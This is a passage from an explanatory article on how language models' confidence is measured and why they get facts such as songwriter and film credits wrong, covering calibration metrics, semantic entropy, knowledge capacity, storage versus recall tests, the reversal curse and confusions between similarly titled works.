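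The tester should therefore also report how well the score ranks answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The *Brier score* combines calibration and ranking by averaging the squared error of each answer:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cⱼ − zⱼ)²

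where cⱼ is the confidence in answer j and zⱼ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confidence of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

For a user, the most practical plot is the curve of accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least t,

coverage(t) = n(c ≥ t) / N

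accuracy(t) = correct(c ≥ t) / n(c ≥ t)

where n(c ≥ t) counts the answers at or above the threshold and correct(c ≥ t) counts the right ones among them. Raising t lowers coverage, and if the score is any good, accuracy rises.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a tester asks a model 200 questions about songwriters, eight times each, and grades the most common answer to each question.

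| Matching answers out of 8 | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 to 7 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 or fewer | 60 | 15 | 45 | 25% | 40% |

The model is overconfident in every group. With the three groups as bins,

ECE = 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.1275

or about 13 percentage points. The ranking is fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.82. The next table shows what happens at three thresholds.

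| Answer only with at least | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Coverage | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 matching answers | 81 | 9 | 110 | 45% | 90% |
| 5 matching answers | 111 | 29 | 60 | 70% | 79% |
| 1 (answer everything) | 126 | 74 | 0 | 100% | 63% |

Answering only the first group cuts the wrong answers from 74 to 9, but it leaves 110 questions unanswered, including 45 that the model would have got right. The model gets 60% of the middle group right, so under the penalty rule those questions are worth answering for a playlist but not for a printed concert programme.

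The 90% accuracy has a margin of error of about six points because it is based on only 90 questions. The tester should also choose the threshold on one set of songs and measure its accuracy on another, or the threshold will look better than it is.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared four OpenAI models on SimpleQA: GPT-4o, o1-preview and a smaller version of each. All four overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage, but the larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. The researchers also asked each question 100 times. On this test, o1-preview was the best calibrated, and the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched its accuracy.

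The experiment probably overstated how overconfident the models were in general. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong, so a model whose 80% confidence was reasonable for questions in general could look overconfident on these. When a model was asked the same question repeatedly, a program grouped its answers by matching text, so "Bryan MacLean" and "Bryan Maclean" might have counted as different names, which would have made the model look less consistent than it was.

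### What post-training does to the scores

When a model that has only been through pretraining is asked the same question many times, the share of samples in which it gives an answer is usually close to the probability that the answer is correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models from four families each question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from SimpleQA, the easier trivia set TriviaQA and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the pretrained models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without working through the problem first.

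The loss that pretraining minimises may explain why pretrained models can be well calibrated. Suppose that a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time on certain questions but is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from those answers would reduce the loss, so training should already have made that change if the model could learn it easily. Training on people's preferences between responses minimises a different loss, so the argument does not apply there. Three versions of Mistral 7B fit this explanation. The pretrained version and one trained further on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained on preferences was badly overconfident.

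*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of earlier work, notes that the calibration of token probabilities may also worsen during this stage, and that the model's stated confidence can then be closer to its true accuracy than those probabilities are. A poorly calibrated score can still rank answers, and a tester with reference answers can recalibrate it. For example, if an assistant's unanimous answers are right 90% of the time on a test set, the tester can treat unanimity as 90% confidence on similar questions.

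The percentages a model states depend on post-training, which teaches it to respond when asked for its confidence. In small models they are often useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with three to nine billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models on scientific questions, and only a slight improvement in models that reason before answering.

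### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer large models can do much better on trivia. Meyer and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash's stated percentages and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5's, with ECEs of 3 and 5 points. Measuring confidence by agreement with three additional answers gave lower AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. This comparison slightly disadvantages repeated sampling, because three extra answers allow only four different scores. The results are also imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors.

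Wang and colleagues found the opposite for calibration. They tested five commercial models, from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families, on three sets of open questions, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. Answer frequency had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in most combinations of model and test. The difficulty of the questions may explain why the results differ. A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer is nearly calibrated on trivia that it gets 92% right, but far too confident on questions that it mostly gets wrong. Questions about who wrote an obscure song are closer to the ones it mostly gets wrong.

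Some recent models report high confidence in nearly all their answers. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%, and only 9% had one below 50%. These models were answering from documents, so closed-book results may differ.

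A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always beat older ones. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) repeated SimpleQA's stated-confidence test on facts about software development. As in the 2024 test, accuracy rose with confidence, but every model was overconfident.

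One way to detect unfounded confidence is to ask the model about rival answers too. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had GPT-4.1 generate ten alternatives to each of its SimpleQA answers and state its confidence in every one. The total confidence tended to be higher on questions it got wrong. If a model is 90% confident that Bryan MacLean was the sole writer of a song and, in a separate conversation, 80% confident that Arthur Lee was, the 90% means little.

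Wrong reference answers distort all these measurements. When Meyer and colleagues checked the answers marked wrong, the two models' measured accuracy rose from 86% and 88% to 91% and 92%. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam singles titles, although he won eight, so a model that correctly answered "eight" with 99% confidence would look badly overconfident.

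### Semantic entropy

Counting only the most common answer ignores how the other answers are spread. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed, uses the whole distribution. It takes four steps:

1. Ask the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement, so "Bryan MacLean" and "It was Bryan MacLean" go into the same group.
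3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c. With token probabilities, add up the probabilities of the answers in the group and scale the totals so that they sum to one. Without them, use the group's share of the ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

Suppose that six answers name MacLean, three name Arthur Lee and one names Neil Young. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

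The entropy of the ten answers would be zero if they all agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. If six answers were MacLean and four were Lee, it would be 0.67. If six were MacLean and the other four were all different names, it would be 1.23, although the most common answer has a 60% share in both cases.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of question sets and models, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. Its average AUROC for predicting errors was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The version without token probabilities did about as well, so the method also works on closed models.

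The grouping step can go wrong. In one example, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Names are easier to group than sentences or dates, so for songwriters the method probably improves only slightly on a simple count of matching names.

Later results have been mixed. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595 on a different benchmark, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.825. Semantic entropy's main weakness, which Farquhar and colleagues stated themselves, is that it detects answers that vary at random but not errors that the model has learned and repeats.

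### The same wrong name every time

Suppose a model names Arthur Lee as the writer of "Old Man" in every reply. Agreement is then 100% and semantic entropy is zero, just as they would be if it always gave the correct answer, MacLean. The nine wrong answers in the invented example's unanimous group may be errors of this kind.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all have the same wrong meaning. They tested how well semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, separated wrong answers from right ones in four open models. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is roughly chance (0.5) or worse. It can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors, which by definition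 do not vary, have lower entropy than correct answers that vary a little.

Self-consistent errors don't seem to disappear as models grow. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of mistakes as models improve. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes identical answers more likely than the usual 1 does, so some of these errors might vary at a higher setting.

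Published estimates of how common it is for a model to repeat an error when asked again vary widely, partly because studies define such errors differently. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash repeated its original mistake in all three additional answers for four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of its eight. Three repetitions are weak evidence that a model always makes the same mistake, since a model that gives a particular wrong name 80% of the time would repeat it three times in a row about half the time.

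*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) covers only errors on facts that three small open models could state correctly under another prompt. The models made between 9% and 43% of those errors with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure, so a confident wrong answer doesn't prove that the model never learned the right one.

Rewording a question catches some errors that repeating it misses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using ten paraphrases of each question and several instructions and sampling settings. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one variation and 36% incorrectly every time, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer.

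Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain cut that 36% to 4%. For most of the rest, the model now expressed uncertainty at least once. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the errors in the remaining 4%. A tester could treat a single "I don't know" among several rewordings as a warning, but would first need to measure how often it appears on questions the model gets right. Kim and colleagues labelled only the questions with a wrong first answer, so their figures don't measure how many false alarms this would cause.

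A second model can also help catch errors that the first keeps making. When Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. For songwriter credits, the tester could check each unanimous answer with a model from a different company and look up the song wherever the two disagree. Both models may have learned the same false credit from the web, so the tester would also need to check a sample of the matching answers against the official credits.

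## Telling missing facts from failed recall, and what model size changes

A model that names Arthur Lee as the writer of "Old Man" may never have learned that Bryan MacLean wrote it, or it may have stored the right name and failed to produce it when asked. These failures look the same to the user but have different remedies. A larger model, or more training text about the song, can supply a missing fact. Rewording the question or letting the model reason before answering helps mainly if the fact is already stored. Researchers distinguish *encoding*, storing a fact in the weights, from *recall*, producing it when asked, and *recognition*, picking it out of a list.

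### How many facts fit in a model

In theory, even a fairly small model has room for all the film credits in IMDb. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by inventing up to 20 million people and training language models only on their biographies. They drew nearly all the details at random, including birth dates, universities and employers, so a model could not infer them. They then calculated from a model's accuracy how many bits of information it must have stored. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one songwriter from 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits.

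Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Identifying one of IMDb's 15 million names takes about 24 bits, so its 228 million credits take about 5.5 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fit in fewer than 3 billion parameters. This estimate leaves out the titles, the roles and everything else a model has to learn, but lack of space alone still can't explain why a model with hundreds of billions of parameters gets an obscure director wrong.

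Other estimates differ because researchers measured different things. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their approach with different small models and got about 0.8. Reproducing a random string is also different from answering a question, so the 2-bit figure is the most relevant one for credits. The usual range of 2 to 4 bits is only a rough guide.

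Facts are much harder to learn from real training text than from a set of clean biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, at seven parts junk to one part useful, the model's capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 appearances, capacity was slightly lower than it had been with 100 appearances and no junk. Starting every useful passage with a special marker, much like a website's name, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A songwriter credit that appears a few dozen times on scattered web pages is therefore hard to learn, even for a model with plenty of spare capacity.

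### How often the training text states the fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the classic evidence from real text, using models whose training text was public. For each trivia question, a program counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

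The counts are overestimates, because a document can mention a song and its writer without connecting them. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

Human readers with the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder for everyone. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every document they had counted as relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many such documents and barely changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

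They also estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. They got this figure by extending a line fitted to a single family of models from 2022, when training sets contained hundreds of billions of tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a later model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A fact that appeared ten times in the older text may appear far more often in the newer text, so the forecast is now mainly of historical interest.

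More recent figures from Li support the view that a subject's fame doesn't make up for a fact being rarely mentioned. For the most obscure institutions and places in Li's test, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding year 26% of the time. For the most prominent, they gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year 47% of the time, so fame helped much more with names than with dates. Academic journals were easier than their prominence would predict, probably because every citation of an article repeats the journal's name.

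### What a tenfold increase in size adds

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has 1,400 questions, with 200 in each of seven levels of obscurity. Li tested 201 models, asking each question once with no search tool, and took the average of the seven accuracies as the overall score. For 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score closely followed the logarithm of size:

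A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

Here A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. (The 0.242 comes from working backwards through Li's published estimates.) The formula gives about 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 54% for 70 billion and 69% for 700 billion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores among these models (R² = 0.91).

The gain depends heavily on how obscure the facts are.

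| Level of obscurity | Percentage points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

Model size makes little difference for the best-known facts, because small models already have most of them, or for the most obscure ones, which even the largest open models mostly get wrong. A larger model should therefore help most with moderately known songs and films.

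Scores rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size partly because of how the test was designed. Li set the levels using six increasingly large models, and the five open ones grow by a factor of roughly 4 to 15 at each step. But published SimpleQA scores for ten open models independently support the trend. They also followed the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.90, although nobody had sorted those questions by model size.

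Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total parameter count predicted Li's scores better than their active count did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), an independent re-analysis of Li's first version, attributes part of that difference to the narrow range of active sizes among the models, but still found that a mixture with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active behaved like an ordinary model with 600 billion. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests on biographies, mixtures also stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models of the same total size, while using under 9% of their parameters at a time. Someone choosing an open model to fill in film credits should therefore compare total sizes.

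Newer models scored barely higher than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33. The top of that range is about four points a year, so a small improvement is possible. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about two points a month. A new small model may reason much better than an old one but be hardly any better at naming songwriters. The result held when the re-analysis repeated the calculation in several ways, for example by comparing models only within the same company.

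### What Li's scores can't show

Li counts a declined question as a wrong answer, so the score can understate how many facts a cautious model has stored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. At the fifth level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Claude Sonnet 4 may well have stored many of those facts, but the test can't measure how many, so that model's score is best read as a minimum.

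Some questions also had bad reference answers. The re-analysis flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because of shared names. It also mentions the film *The Greater Barrier*, for which Wikipedia lists four screenwriters but Li's reference answer names only one. Li later removed 89 questions, which raised the R² from 0.90 to 0.91, so these faults hardly affected the overall trend.

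They mattered more when Li tried to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. Li's first estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. The re-analysis, which changed the scoring and removed the flagged questions, produced an estimate of about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In a reply to the re-analysis, Li accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of a closed model. The link between size and knowledge is well supported for open models, but these size estimates for closed models are unreliable.

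Only a small part of the test covers film and music credits, and most of it covers founding years, places and computer scientists. More importantly, one plain question can't show whether the model lacks a fact or has stored it but failed to produce it.

### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) describe WikiProfile, a test they built at Google to tell missing facts from failed recall. It has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten ways of asking about each one. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

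| Type of task | Number | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1 | The start of the article, cut off just before Paterson's name |
| Question in context | 1 | The same text, followed by a question about the bassist |
| Direct question | 2 | A question asking which bassist formed Love and Money with the three others |
| Reverse question | 2 | A question asking which band Paterson formed with them |
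| Multiple choice | 4 | Each direct and reverse question with four options |

A question is direct if it follows the order of the article and reverse if it goes against that order. The two direct questions differ only in wording, as do the two reverse ones.

Each model answered every task eight times at temperature 1. Its grade on a task was the share of correct replies among those that were either correct or wrong, leaving out declined and partly correct ones, and it passed if the grade was above one half. Calderon and colleagues treated a fact as *encoded* if the model, with thinking switched off, passed at least one of the two tasks that included the article text. They treated it as *known* if the model passed all four direct and reverse questions without answer options. These rules give five profiles.

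| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts or guessed correctly. The encoding tasks may also have failed to detect a fact the model had stored.

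Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and a version with web search helped discard any that had more than one answer. If any question about a fact failed this check, the whole fact was dropped. People then checked the facts on which every leading model had failed at least one question, and removed 43.

### What 13 models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts, and with thinking they failed to recall 11% to 12%. Most of these leading models' errors were therefore failures of recall.

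Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, these encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of pages, which shows where the model has difficulty with little-known subjects. The second and third rows are percentages of encoded facts.

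| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed | Least viewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled with or without thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that Gemini reliably recalled about 60% of the least-viewed facts without thinking. It had stored another 35% but did not reliably recall them, and it had not stored the remaining 5% or so.

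The definitions account for some of the gap between storage and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to get credit for encoding a fact, but all four to get credit for knowing it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would appear to encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, even though all the tasks were equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but the comparison is still uneven.

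People who want to know who wrote a song usually ask one direct question. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 passed both wordings for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. About 17% is therefore a better estimate of how often it fails to recall a stored Wikipedia fact when asked an ordinary question.

The encoding tasks also give the model more help than a plain question does. For example, a paragraph about a Scottish band from the 1980s narrows down who its bassist could be. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts a model could guess, but some of the 95% to 98% may still be good guesses.

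### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the leading models had encoded but failed to recall without it. For facts they had not encoded, it succeeded at most 20% of the time. It also helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on the least-viewed facts and 11 on the most-viewed, and GPT-5 gained 19 on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

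Models that developers had trained to think gave the right answer more consistently when they did so. More varied answers can't be the main reason, because variety alone would only make a model more likely to get the right answer at least once. The related facts that the models list while thinking probably matter more. Gemma 3 had no such training. When Calderon and colleagues told it to reason step by step, most versions were more likely to find the right answer at least once but gave it less consistently. A tester can't assume that adding "think step by step" to a prompt will help as much as a built-in thinking mode.

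### The reversal curse

A model that can name a song's writer may be unable to name the song when given the writer. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem with invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. They trained GPT-3 further on 30 paraphrases of each fact about such people. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description did, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne."

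| Order in the training sentences | Correct when asked for the name | Correct when asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Training a model on a fact stated in one order does not teach it the reverse. A model that had seen only sentences beginning with Uriah Hawthorne's name could not answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and gave his name no higher a probability than a random one. But models can answer in either direction when a sentence such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" is in the prompt.

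Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified 79% of them. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4's training may have made it reluctant to discuss private people, but Llama models without any such training were also much better at identifying the parent than the celebrity.

The problem is easy to miss for famous works because, as *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out, web text probably states the most common facts in both orders. Many pages say that Paul McCartney wrote "Yesterday", and many others say that "Yesterday" is by McCartney. An obscure song may appear only in track listings that give the title before the writer, so a model could learn to name the writer from the title but not the title from the writer.

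WikiProfile found a much smaller effect in newer models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74.0% when asked in reverse. When models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models encode the connection in both directions but have trouble producing the answer when asked in reverse.

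Their multiple-choice results are weaker evidence than they look, because a model can eliminate options. In the reverse question about Paterson, one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question names as the band the other members had left. The two studies also tested different kinds of fact. Berglund and colleagues made sure the model had seen each fact in only one order, and the reverse connection did seem to be absent, whereas models may have read WikiProfile's facts in both orders.

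### Whether the two tests conflict

GPT-5 was among the models that encoded at least 95% of WikiProfile's facts, yet it answered only 44% of the questions at Li's sixth level. These figures are compatible because the tests cover facts of very different prominence. WikiProfile uses facts prominent enough for the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, while Li's hardest levels include computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. Li also put questions in the sixth level because a model with a trillion parameters had failed them, so low scores there partly reflect how the questions were selected. Li's test has no encoding tasks, so it counts a stored fact as missing whenever the model fails to produce it.

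Thinking offers an indirect check, because if it mainly helps with stored facts, it should do little for facts too rare for a model to have learned. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking and found an average gain of 2.3 percentage points. The gain was greatest at the third and fourth levels and disappeared at the seventh. This is consistent with models having stored many of the moderately obscure facts but few of the most obscure ones. However, the comparison is confounded because thinking also made some models decline to answer more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11. A better check would be to follow WikiProfile and give models text from a relevant source before asking Li's hardest questions.

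The tests suggest different priorities for developers. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google's research blog, Calderon and Yona (2026) argue that further gains may come less from larger models or more data than from better use of what models have stored. This is plausible for the largest models and for facts in Wikipedia. But newer open models did barely better than older ones of the same size on Li's test, and they should have done much better if developers had already become much better at improving recall. One possible reason is that many of those models are small, so most of their errors come from missing facts.

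### An obscure B-side and a self-published novel

Neither test covers B-sides or self-published novels, but together they suggest what to expect. If the Wikipedia article about a well-known band's single names the B-side's songwriter, a leading model has probably stored the credit. If that credit behaves like a fact from one of the least-viewed pages in WikiProfile, the main risk is that the model fails to recall it, and thinking should help. Even this may be too optimistic, since a B-side's songwriter rarely appears in the article's opening paragraph.

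A self-published novel with no Wikipedia article is more like the facts at Li's hardest levels. Almost every page listing a novel also names its author, whereas many pages about a song never mention who wrote it, so fifty mentions might give the model nearly fifty chances to learn who wrote a novel but only a handful for a song. But if just a few shop pages mention the novel, the model probably never stored the author's name. Thinking or rewording the question won't help much then, and the user needs a search engine or a book catalogue. The same is true of a B-side by a band that hardly anyone has written about.

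### How to diagnose one wrong credit

WikiProfile's method also works on a small scale. Suppose a model names Arthur Lee as the writer of "Old Man", from Love's 1967 album *Forever Changes*. The tester first confirms that the reference answer is right and that the question fits only one song. The tester should keep search off throughout and thinking off until the last step. Each step needs about eight replies, each in a fresh conversation, and the model passes if more than half are right.

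1. **Reword the question.** Ask who composed the song, or whose name is on the songwriting credit. In WikiProfile, rewording made no significant difference to any model's overall results, but it can still change the answer to a single question.
2. **Reverse it.** Ask which song Bryan MacLean wrote for *Forever Changes* besides "Alone Again Or". Without that last detail, the question would have two correct answers.
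3. **Offer a choice.** List MacLean, Lee, Neil Young and another member of Love, and change the order each time. Including the model's own wrong answer makes the test harder to pass by elimination.
4. **Supply source-like context.** Give the model an article about the song or album, cut off just before it names the writer, and then repeat the question. Remove any earlier mention that gives away the answer. As a control, do the same with a song from the album that Lee wrote. If the model names MacLean for both, it is probably guessing from the context.
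5. **Switch thinking on.** Repeat the original question with the model's built-in thinking mode.

| Result | Most likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Right after rewording | The model has the fact, but recall depends on the wording | Ask in several ways and compare the answers |
| Right with context, and the control is right too | The model has the fact but can't recall it from a plain question | Switch thinking on, or add details such as the album and year |
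| Right only with thinking | Probably a stored fact that is hard to recall, possibly a good guess | Keep thinking on for similar questions |
| Right from title to writer, wrong in reverse | The model learned the credit mainly in one direction | Ask for the writer, not the song |
| Right only with a list of names | Weak evidence of a stored fact | Try more context before deciding |
| Wrong every time, with different names | The fact is probably missing | Use a database or a larger model |

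Results near the halfway mark need more replies, because a model that gets a question right half the time has about a 36% chance of passing with eight replies. Multiple-choice questions need particular caution, because a model that guesses one of four names and repeats it has a 25% chance of passing, compared with 3% for a model that picks at random each time.

If the model declines to answer, the tester should ask again for its best guess. If the model gives the same wrong name at every step, it may not have learned the right credit, but it may also have learned a false credit or a much stronger link between the song and someone else.

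## Why the wrong answer is so often a plausible name

When a language model gets a credit wrong, the name it gives seldom seems random. A wrong director is usually a real director, often one with some link to the film, its title or its cast.

### Works that share a title

Shared titles produce some of the clearest examples. In the test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk as the author of Stuart Woods's *Choke*. The question dated the book to 1996, probably from a paperback edition, since Woods's thriller first came out in 1995. Either date rules out Palahniuk's novel, which was published later.

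Models can also confuse films that share a title. Gracenote's *Ungrounded LLM fabricates every detail for nearly 1 in 5* (2026), an announcement from a company that sells film and television data, describes a model that confused *Trucker*, a 2024 horror-thriller, with a 2008 film of the same name. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4 and lists both casts. Errol Sack's 2024 film features Katherine Gibson, Dare Taylor and Chuck Cirino. The model gave the right year but named Michelle Monaghan, Nathan Fillion and Benjamin Bratt, who starred in James Mottern's 2008 film. It also gave the older film's plot, genre and running time.

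A model can confuse two works even when their titles don't match exactly. For *Heel*, a 2025 thriller with Stephen Graham and Andrea Riseborough, the same model listed the cast of *Heels*, a drama series that ran from 2021 to 2023.

A short calculation shows how a famous work can prevail even when the question includes a detail that excludes it. Suppose that the training text links the title *Choke* to Palahniuk 99 times for every time it links it to Woods. Adding the year changes the odds in Palahniuk's favour to

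99 × P(1996 | Palahniuk's book) / P(1996 | Woods's book)

A person who knows both publication dates would set the first probability to zero, which makes the odds zero. But if a model has only learned that "1996" is 20 times as common near Woods's book, the odds are 99 / 20, or about 5 to 1, and Palahniuk still has a probability of 83%. These numbers are invented, and a model doesn't explicitly do this calculation, but learning to predict the next token pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text.

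Fame may not be the whole explanation. *Heel* is so recent that the training text may not have mentioned it, and that text may have said very little about the newer *Trucker*. The model would then have had no correct cast to recall, and the older title would have been the closest match. To find out, a tester would need to check whether the model has stored the right names, as WikiProfile does for facts from Wikipedia.

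### Names that often appear together

Similar errors occur when no works share a title. In another example from Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 gave Balliol as the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. The right answer is Churchill College, Cambridge, but Balliol is next door to Trinity and many texts must mention them together. Most people known for a film are actors, and GPT-4 also described Tj Singh as one, though he worked on the visual effects of *John Carter*.

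*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares such errors with the training text of OLMo 7B, which is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model named Fei-Fei Li, then the journalist Emine Saner, then Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. The paper reports 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. The zero probably reflects the search method, since the model did name Li, but the imbalance is clear.

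The paper calls this *knowledge overshadowing*. The answer fits the part of the question that is much more common in the training text ("AI scientist") but not the rarer part ("female"). The paper gives only five prompts of this kind, which is enough to illustrate the idea but not to measure how often it happens.

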